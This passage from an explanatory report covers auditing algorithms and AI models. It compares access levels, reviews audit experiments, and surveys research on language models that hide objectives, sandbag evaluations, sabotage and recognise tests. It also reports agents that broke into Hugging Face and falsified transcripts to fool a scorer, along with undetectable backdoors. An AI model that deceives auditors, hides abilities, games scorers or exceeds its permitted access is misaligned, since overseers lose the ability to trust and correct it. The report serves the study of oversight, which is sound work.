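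The terms of access matter as much as the right to it. Cybergenetics had offered an inspection at a place and time of its choosing, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for a breach. Adams, the expert hired by Pickett's lawyers, objected that he could not run the program or email specialists in biology and statistics. According to *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, one judge in the Massachusetts litigation over the Alcotest 9510 limited the experts to reading the code without running it (static analysis), while another also let them run the software as they examined it (dynamic analysis).

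Rowe and Prior (2022), in *Procuring Algorithmic Transparency*, suggest avoiding such disputes by settling access in the purchase contract, while the government still has bargaining power. New Jersey's contract with Draeger for the Alcotest instead forbade the State to reverse engineer the machine, according to Seton Hall Law's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* (2010).

### Would more testing have found the faults?

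The answer depends on the kind of fault, and on whether the extra tests differ from the earlier ones.

| Fault | How it came to light | Would more testing have found it? | Effort of examining the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's test recognition | Road tests | Yes, and it did, once conditions changed | Under two minutes per file, after researchers had built a search tool |
| Alcotest's overflow error | Review by the maker's expert | Yes, with three breaths that disagreed | Two firms and ten extra days of hearings |
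| Alcotest's fuel cell correction | Testimony by a programmer | Possibly, with old fuel cells | Both firms missed it |
| New York's discarded DNA data | Review by a defence expert | Only by comparison with a separate copy of the method | An expert's review under a court order |

The overflow error was rare. The court estimated that up to 5 per cent of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath. If each of the six readings is equally likely to be the lowest, the machine would overlook the lowest reading in about one test in 120. Tests with a single known solution would never reveal the error, because the readings agree and the machine does not require a third breath. But the machine printed all six readings correctly, so anyone who knew the rules for choosing the result could have recalculated the results in stored reports and found the mismatch without seeing the code.

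Outside testers would have found it harder to detect that New York's program discarded data. Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a crime scene sample, so a tester cannot mark an answer right or wrong. A second team could have written its own program from the published method and compared the results. The differences would have shown that something was wrong, and the team could then have asked the laboratory to explain them. This might have cost more than reading the code.

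Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years exaggerates how long a useful review takes. It assumes that one person reads every line at the same slow pace. The two Alcotest firms finished, and the court's hearings ended, within six months of the order for a review. Reviewers can also concentrate on the parts of the code that discard data, handle unusual cases or depend on test conditions. But a targeted search can miss whatever the searcher did not think of. The program that looked for Volkswagen's curves, for example, would have missed Fiat's timer.

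### What carries over to a neural network

The ordinary software around a neural network can also contain undisclosed steps and errors that appear only under rare conditions. A face recognition system might discard photographs it rates as poor quality before calculating a score, or mishandle a search that returns an unusual number of candidates.

A network might also learn to behave differently under test without anyone writing a rule for it, and some language models do detect when they are being tested. Reading the source code would not reveal such behaviour. Having the weights would help less than having Volkswagen's settings did, because the numbers in those settings had a plain meaning and a network's weights do not. Contag and colleagues could plot the settings as distance against time and overlay the official tests.

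The method that exposed Volkswagen is easier to apply to AI systems, because it requires only testing under conditions that the maker did not expect. FIDO's laboratories, for example, test face verification products with a harness that the vendor supplies, so a dishonest vendor's software could easily detect a test. A laboratory could guard against this by having some of its volunteers open accounts through a bank's normal app, without telling the vendor who they were.

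## How much access an auditor needs: the argument and an experiment

The engineers who exposed Volkswagen needed only cars, roads and measuring equipment, while courts in New Jersey ordered access to source code. Researchers have tried to work out more generally how much access an auditor needs, and in November 2026 three of them measured what auditors gain from extra access.

Casper and colleagues list five limitations of black-box testing. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms from their outputs, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe.

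### Five limitations and an auditor's reply

An AI system can receive far more inputs than anybody could try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that these guesses miss unusual failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that somebody planted during training). O'Neil replied that she uses all the historical data she can get instead of guessing, and so sees how the system treated actual people.

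That is a good answer for software that has already judged thousands of loan or job applicants, but it doesn't help with an unreleased product or an attack that nobody has tried. Her method also requires more than query access, because a company has to hand over its records or a regulator has to demand them. Casper and colleagues would class such records as outside-the-box information.

A tester with white-box access can search for bad inputs more systematically, by calculating which change to an input pushes the model furthest towards a failure. Black-box testers can get some of the same benefit by computing attacks on an open model and then trying them on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

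Black-box access also prevents a tester from studying the parts of a system separately. O'Neil agrees, but says that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where. If a system treats Black patients badly, the auditor can report that, and whoever repairs the system can look for the fault. That is enough for most audits of discrimination. But sometimes an auditor has to test the parts to learn whether anything is wrong. A chatbot may refuse dangerous requests only because a separate filter blocks them. An auditor who tested only the whole product would find no problem, yet anyone who obtained the model without the filter would have a dangerous tool.

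Casper and colleagues also object that black-box results can mislead. The results depend on the inputs the tester chose, and a system may pass simple tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw. O'Neil does not care about the reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, and she recommends a battery of tests instead of one. She told a commenter on the post that even a system people think they understand needs constant monitoring.

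Here they disagree on a factual question, whether a system that has passed its tests so far will keep behaving well. Volkswagen's cars consistently passed the official test, and more tests might not have caught the cheating if the company had known them in advance. Using real records, as O'Neil prefers, makes this kind of cheating harder, though her post does not discuss developers who cheat.

The two sides mostly agree about explanations. Some black-box methods are meant to explain a decision by changing the input until the output changes. They might show, for example, that a rejected borrower would have got the loan with a higher income. Casper and colleagues say that such methods often fail to identify what really caused the decision, and that language models' accounts of their own reasoning tend not to match how they actually reached their answers. O'Neil thinks that nearly all explanations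 of algorithms are nonsense and that auditors should test for harm instead. But auditors can't always ignore explanations. In some places, including the European Union, people harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation, and somebody has to check whether it is true. White-box methods give that person more information, but they are imperfect too.

The last limitation of black-box tests is that they offer little help with repairs. A developer can retrain the model on the inputs that went wrong, but this may leave the underlying problem in place. O'Neil accepts this limitation and doesn't consider it a problem, because an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find faults, or to find only those that are easy to fix. She is right about the conflict of interest, and Casper and colleagues themselves recommend rules like those that keep financial auditors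 independent. But an auditor can diagnose a fault without being paid to repair it. Whether a repair fixes the underlying problem can also affect the auditor's verdict. Researchers have removed most of the safety training from large language models by retraining them on a small number of harmful examples. If customers will be able to retrain a model, an auditor who can only send it queries may greatly overestimate how safe it will be.

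So O'Neil accepts that three of the five limitations exist but denies that they matter to an auditor. The two sides disagree on the facts about the other two, untested inputs and misleading results, and much of that disagreement arises because they have different systems in mind. O'Neil describes systems with a record of decisions about people, where the harm shows up in the statistics. Casper and colleagues are also concerned with general-purpose models before release, where a single rare failure may matter most.

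Casper and colleagues' strongest argument for white-box access, which O'Neil does not address, is that queries can reveal a failure but are poor evidence that no failure exists. They give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot flatters its users' political views. A black-box tester could only try many conversations and look for flattery, while a white-box tester could check whether the model's internal values indicate if the user is conservative or liberal. If they do not, the model cannot be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. In practice this test will seldom be conclusive, because a capable language model probably does register the user's politics, and a tester who finds no trace may have looked in the wrong way.

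### What source code adds

Source code plays a modest part even in this case for deeper access. Casper and colleagues value it mainly because it saves time. An auditor who wants to retrain a model to look for hidden abilities needs carefully configured software, and reusing the developer's code is quicker than recreating what may have taken weeks or months to get right. They expect auditors to learn more about risks from other information, such as the results of the developer's own tests and what the developer did about them.

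In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. It is insufficient because even experts cannot always tell from the code how a program will behave, and they may not know whether the code they read is the code that made the decision. It is often unnecessary because an organisation can use cryptography to commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it followed the rule, without revealing it.

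The breath tester supports the claim that reading the code is not sufficient, since two firms did so and missed a correction to the fuel cell readings. But reading the code can still be useful, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A defence expert read the code of New York's DNA program and found that it discarded data. The only practical alternative would have been to write a second program.

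To reduce the risk of leaks from deeper access, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Alternatively, the developer could give auditors full access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors would use these to write tests, which the developer would run on the real model. This keeps the weights safe, but the auditors have to trust the developer to run the tests honestly.

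### The case for black-box access as a minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines the minimum access an auditor needs. It compares four things a company could disclose: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model itself.

Each of the first three can reveal a problem. Around 2017, for example, the formula that ranked posts on Facebook gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Only in 2019 did the company's data scientists find that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An outside auditor who had seen the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it.

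But developers can train very different models from the same data, with the same procedure, or on the same design, so none of the three determines how the finished system behaves. Only the trained model gives evidence about the product people will use. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor must at least be able to query it.

Cen and Alur also give practical reasons. Queries expose few trade secrets. An auditor can run the same test on products with different designs and repeat it after each update. The auditor can also try situations that have not yet arisen, which O'Neil's historical records do not allow. They add that an AI system is easier to test than a human hiring panel, whose members could behave better while someone was watching.

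That comparison overstates what an auditor can learn by testing software from the outside. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but a company can program its product to recognise a test, or send the auditor's queries to a different model. They list manipulation among the problems for future work. They also accept that black-box access is only a minimum, because an auditor cannot tell from outputs what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

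### An audit as a hypothesis test

To decide how much more an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test, the statistician's method for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to overturn a starting assumption. They express the legal requirement as a quantity g(f), which is zero or less if the system f complies. For a hiring tool that may select two groups at rates differing by at most η,

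g(f) = |selection rate for group 1 − selection rate for group 2| − η.

The auditor then has to choose a starting assumption. If the law presumes compliance, the tool passes unless the data show that g(f) is above zero. If the law presumes non-compliance, the tool fails unless the data show that g(f) is zero or less.

With little data, the choice of presumption can decide the result. Suppose the law allows a gap of 5 percentage points, and an auditor tests 200 applicants from each group. The tool selects 30 per cent of one group and 27 per cent of the other. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the true gap could be as high as about 10 points. The tool therefore passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if it presumes non-compliance. Under a presumption of compliance, the tool would pass this test even with a measured gap of 11 points. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the auditor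 would need to test about 2,750 applicants from each group for a tool with a measured gap of 3 points to pass.

The starting assumption also determines who benefits from a lack of evidence. A company that the law presumes compliant does best by releasing as little data as possible, while one that has to prove its compliance has a reason to release more. The National Physical Laboratory's condition on statistical significance amounts to a presumption of compliance, because it let the police software pass more easily in a small study.

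New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but do not say whether the starting assumption is that the tool is fair. As Cen and Alur point out, only evidence against the starting assumption can be significant. If the city presumes that a tool is fair and it is, no amount of data should produce a significant result.

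The framework also helps determine how much access an audit needs, because an auditor can work out what evidence would overturn the assumption. Local Law 144 concerns selection rates, which an auditor can estimate by running a suitable sample of applicants through the tool, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access. They expect some other audits, such as checks on whether a developer has made a model forget somebody's data, to need more information.

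### An experiment with access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested such questions by experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Cen is the researcher who had argued for black-box access as the minimum. The team trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how far into the audited model the probe had access, how many queries or examples it had, and how large it was. The probe's size represented the auditor's computing power.

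Probes with the least access received only the model's answer. Greater access added the numerical score or word probabilities behind the answer, and then the activations of the model's hidden layers (the stages between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. No probe received source code, weights or training data, so the experiment cannot show how useful those would be.

**Estimating a fairness gap.** The probe had to estimate a model's demographic parity gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

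gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

If a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models, each with only five inputs, on invented data and adjusted the training to produce a wide range of gaps. The probe used each model's responses to between 4 and 100 queries.

Deeper access reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

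Access mattered little because the gap between the groups is defined by the model's outputs. An auditor who has the model's answers for a sample of people can average them, and knowing how the model reached each answer would not change the average. The remaining uncertainty is about people outside the sample. If an auditor just averages yes-or-no answers to n queries, half from each group, the standard error of the gap is at most about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for 4 queries, 0.1 for 100 and 0.02 for 2,500. Access to hidden layers can help a little, because the auditor can use them to predict the model's answers for people who were not sampled.

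For the same reason, NIST can measure demographic differences in face recognition without looking inside the software. A false match rate is also an average of outputs, and NIST has millions of photographs to average over.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The probe saw the query and the response and had to decide whether they matched. Goyal and colleagues used another 1,500 small models with five inputs. To make the swaps hard to spot, they chose substitute inputs that were similar to the real one and for which the model had a similar level of confidence but gave the opposite answer.

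They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen swapped response than to a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

With only the yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and still carries traces of it. Those gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, well short of reliable, although the average includes probes with hardly any data. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little improvement.

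Less careful cheating was much easier to catch. When Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input with the opposite answer, without matching the confidence, the numerical score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

Despite the result at 0.50, a real black-box auditor could check for cheating by sending the same query through an ordinary customer's account and seeing whether the answers differ. The probe had only a single "yes" from an unfamiliar model and nothing to compare it with. Access to hidden layers would not stop every cheat either. A developer could run the auditor's queries through a different, better-behaved model and return that model's activations, which would match the queries perfectly. To rule this out, the auditor would need proof of which model produced the answers.

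**Detecting lies.** The third task used four full-sized language models with downloadable weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. For example, Llama falsely answered that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine when asked whether it is the name of a city. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

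| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored slightly higher than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.92 against 0.90), and the probe did best with plenty of both. The layers further in added very little, so an auditor could ask a developer for one layer instead of all of them and lose almost nothing on this task. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe's size changed the score by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the model.

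The averages hide large differences between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller probe, the text alone gave a score of 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. A regulator who tested only Gemma before deciding how much access auditors need would set the requirement too low for Mistral.

These figures probably understate what black-box auditors can do. The probe received only a compressed count of the words in the replies, without their order, so it could not read them as a person would. The lies were false answers to factual questions, so an auditor could have caught nearly all of them by looking up the facts or by asking the model again without the instruction to deceive. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may do better with the same resources. Internal access would be more valuable for catching lies that nobody can check by looking up the facts, such as a model's false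 account of its own abilities.

But the probes did badly when Goyal and colleagues tried them, without retraining, on three new kinds of lie. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it could answer. In the second, it deliberately chose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test. In the third, it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately wrong test answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

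More training data sometimes lowered scores on new kinds of lie. With full access, the average fell from 0.70 with 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000. The probes had probably learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. Full access still gave better results than text alone in every comparison Goyal and colleagues report for the new lies, but it did not make up for training the probes on the wrong examples.

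The results from the two tasks with tiny models may not carry over to large models. The finding about fairness gaps is more likely to carry over, because it follows from how the gap is defined. How much each hidden layer helps to detect a swapped answer could be different in a model with billions of weights.

### Auditing with fewer queries

If data matter most in fairness audits, auditors can benefit from choosing their queries well. Queries cost money, and providers limit how many a customer may send. An auditor who wants to compare many groups in several languages, and to repeat the test after each update, can soon run out of queries.

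Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method that decides which query to send next. It requires a large collection of texts that people have already labelled with the right answer and the group concerned. The method then works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a small, balanced set of texts to the system and records the scores it returns.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to imitate those scores. One has the largest gap between groups that is consistent with the scores so far, and the other has the smallest.
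3. The true gap should lie somewhere between the two.
4. The auditor next sends the texts on which the two imitations disagree most, since the answers will rule out the most possibilities.
5. The auditor repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

Hartmann and colleagues measured the gap as the difference in AUROC between two groups, or how much better the system ranks texts about one group than about the other. They first audited a hate speech detector that they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. Their method needed 144 queries on average to bring the error below 0.02, while ordinary sampling, balanced by group, needed 5,956. They then tested how GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Their method needed 340 queries for this test, and ordinary sampling needed 1,748.

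The second result, for GPT-4.1-mini, is a better guide to real audits because the hate speech detector belonged to the same family of models as the imitations, which probably made it easier to imitate. With GPT-4.1-mini, the method did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 queries or so. It also saved much less when the auditor could accept an error of 0.05, needing 148 queries instead of 212. The gaps in GPT-4.1-mini were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so even an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

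The method also adds computing costs, because the auditor must repeatedly train the imitations on powerful processors. For a cheap commercial service, a few thousand extra queries may cost less than this training. Saving queries matters more where the provider strictly limits them or charges a lot for them.

An auditor can also save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) applies this idea to Cen and Alur's hypothesis test. After each answer, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above the legal limit and a gap below it. The audit ends when one fits better than the other by a large enough margin. If the queries run out first, the result is inconclusive.

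Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that when a system's gap was close to the limit, the audit often reached no verdict within a realistic number of queries. This is because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so a gap one percentage point from the limit takes about 100 times as many queries to distinguish from it as a gap ten points away. A company whose product is slightly over the limit therefore has a good chance of avoiding a clear failure.

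They also tested whether an auditor needs fewer queries when it can see the system's numerical scores as well as its decisions. Scores could greatly reduce the number of queries for demographic parity, but the benefit was less consistent for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval.

Scores can also measure something slightly different from what matters under the law. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. Everybody in one group scores 0.55, while half of the other group score 0.3 and half score 0.8. The average score is 0.55 in both groups, but the lender approves all of the first group and only half of the second. An auditor who compared average scores would miss this gap, even though it can be found from the decisions alone.

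## Auditing language models for hidden aims and dangerous abilities

A fairness audit estimates an average, so a large and well-chosen sample of queries is usually enough. Safety auditors of general-purpose language models often want to know whether a model ever does something, such as lie about its aims or help someone build a weapon, and they can't determine that from an average.

A tester can collect a representative sample of the photographs that a face matcher will receive, but a language model accepts any text. Such models read text in units of roughly a word. With 100,000 possible units, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts 20 units long. The behaviour a tester is looking for may also be rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in one conversation in ten million. A tester who runs 100,000 conversations has a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, but if the public has 100 million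 conversations a day with the chatbot, it will give such help about ten times a day.

A language model may also detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Britain's AI Security Institute, cites evidence that leading models can already behave differently during evaluations.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a model they had trained to sabotage Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In a simulated conversation, an employee ordered the model to release another AI system without authorisation. The model wrote in its reasoning that this might be a test, and that refusing might give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, and a tester who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

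### A model trained to hide its objective

In March 2025 Anthropic published an exercise in which auditors with different kinds of access looked for a hidden aim that its researchers had planted in a version of Claude. Developers often train a chatbot with a second model, called a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. Anthropic's researchers taught this version of Claude that reward models have 52 quirks, all invented, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes where it does not belong. They trained it to pursue high scores over what people wanted, and then to conceal this when asked.

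Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with the weights and samples of the training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through an API, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, said audits like these take a team a few days.

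The result supports deeper access but does not show that auditors need the weights. The successful teams also had the training data, which counts as outside-the-box information, and the fourth team did not. With only four teams, nobody can tell whether the weights or the data made the difference. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, suggests that both did. When Anthropic had AI agents repeat the exercise, it found that tools for reading the model's internals and a search through the training data were both key to success. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used the exercise while developing the agents, so these figures may be too high.

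Some of the methods that worked on the original model needed neither weights nor data. The model had learned to conceal its quirks when it answered as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's side of the conversation. When researchers made it write the user's next message, 1.2 per cent of the samples revealed information about the quirks. When they asked it to continue a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4 per cent did. An auditor would need about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one that reveals something. Both methods require an interface that accepts raw text, but ordinary chat products treat everything a customer types as a message to the assistant.

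Developers can also train a model to resist these methods. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the deceptive model from Llama 3.3, a model with downloadable weights, and trained it against interrogation. Both methods then failed almost completely. The researchers took 100 samples with each method, which is convincing evidence for the method that had worked 11.4 per cent of the time but weak evidence for the other, because at its earlier rate of 1.2 per cent, 100 samples would contain no leak about three times in ten.

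### When testing from outside did as well or better

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would catch a model that sabotages the company's work. They prepared five models and trained three of them to do this, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher then read a selection. The researcher correctly classified all five models within two hours. The automated tester's reports had flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because the summaries left out evidence from individual conversations.

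This was an easy case because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to avoid detection. The researcher could also read the models' reasoning, and one model's reasoning included an explicit statement of its goal. Developers may not show that reasoning to customers. Treutlein and colleagues say they have not yet tried models that recognise when they are being tested.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of auditing tools so far, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

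| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that had the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| A tool that altered the target's internal values to make it more honest | 22.3% |

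The three best tools were all black-box, and the investigator did worse with the honesty tool than with no tool. But no kind of tool was best for every behaviour. One model subtly argued against AI regulation. The investigator never found this by chatting, but found it 88 per cent of the time with an activation oracle, a second network that describes the target model's activations in words.

Another model gave glowing feedback only to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that a black-box tool exposed this by making the model write users' messages. In some of these messages, the user introduced themselves as an Anthropic researcher. When the investigator sent those messages back, the model responded with praise.

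The results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the best tools worked little better than plain chat. Faults in real models usually arise as side effects of training, so it is uncertain which group those models resemble.

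AuditBench weakens the case for white-box access less than its averages suggest. Its "black-box" tools require an interface that accepts raw text or lets the tester start the model's reply, which many customers don't get. The investigator also used its tools poorly, often trying a useful one only five to ten times before going back to chat. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same internal information.

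### Models that hide what they can do

Auditors also test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model deliberately does badly on such a test, which is called sandbagging, developers could release it with too few safeguards.

Taylor and colleagues set up a contest to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two of them performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of working time to find the sandbaggers, using conversations and a few tools that read the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers.

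The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, as many as they would have by labeling every model a sandbagger.

Testing from outside failed largely because the first team had trained the sandbagging models to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. The internal tools gave better evidence, but the double negatives caused false alarms.

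Training worked much better for measuring ability than for detecting deception. Training on a single correct worked example restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. An auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model is can use this method without deciding whether the model was hiding anything. The auditor needs either the model's weights or a service that allows training it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

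### METR's six days at OpenAI

In these exercises, the researchers decided what access the auditors would have, but after a real incident the developer usually decides. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings and the terms of access. It appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

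The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

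OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they had built. The researchers could also question OpenAI staff, and spoke with nine of them in some depth, but could not take data directly from the company's systems. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set could not be used to estimate what share of the agents took part. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

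The researchers could not query the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future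 affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Even on these terms, the researchers established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and tried to falsify them. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, but the entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

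The researchers also checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They did all this without source code or weights, but the most useful records were the agents' messages and reasoning, which no outside customer could have seen.

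METR could not run the main model again under different conditions, whereas the engineers who exposed Volkswagen could test the cars on another road. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the programs that the agents had to attack were probably impossible to break into by the permitted route. METR reasonably concludes that such tasks pushed the agents towards cheating, but it could not test this by giving the same model only solvable tasks.

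The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents. The model made errors, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious. METR found no instance of the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed one.

Some readers criticised the terms harshly. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more information. The criticism fairly describes who held the power, but the agreed scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did, because it excluded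 the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

### What even full access can miss

Auditors with complete access to a model can still miss something that somebody has deliberately hidden in it. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that a contractor who trains a model for a customer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will detect.

In one version, the model misbehaves only when the input contains a digital signature, a pattern that nobody can produce without a secret key. A tester who sends queries has practically no chance of finding one, though someone who examined the network's internals might notice the part that checks signatures. In another version, the contractor trains the model normally on the customer's data but secretly chooses the random numbers used in training. Even an auditor with all the weights and training data could not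 tell the result from an untampered model without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

Goldwasser and her co-authors proved the second result for certain simple kinds of network, not for large language models. The result concerns sabotage rather than accidental faults, and it depends on the contractor controlling the random numbers. An auditor who supplied those numbers and supervised the training could block this method, though no inspection of the finished model would reveal it.

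For ordinary faults, the obstacle is the quality of the tools. In AuditBench, two common methods for reading a network's internals helped little with any type of model. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained on hidden layers sometimes did no better than chance on new kinds of lie. In the rebuilt version of Anthropic's deceptive model, researchers found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited the quirks, for example by adding needless decimal places. But it was also active in the original Llama model on text about chemistry. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not.

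Interpretability tools are therefore not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard against a dangerous model, but auditors can still use them to decide what to test. In one of Anthropic's trials, an AI agent found signs inside a model that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

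## Laws on demanding source code: trade agreements and the EU AI Act

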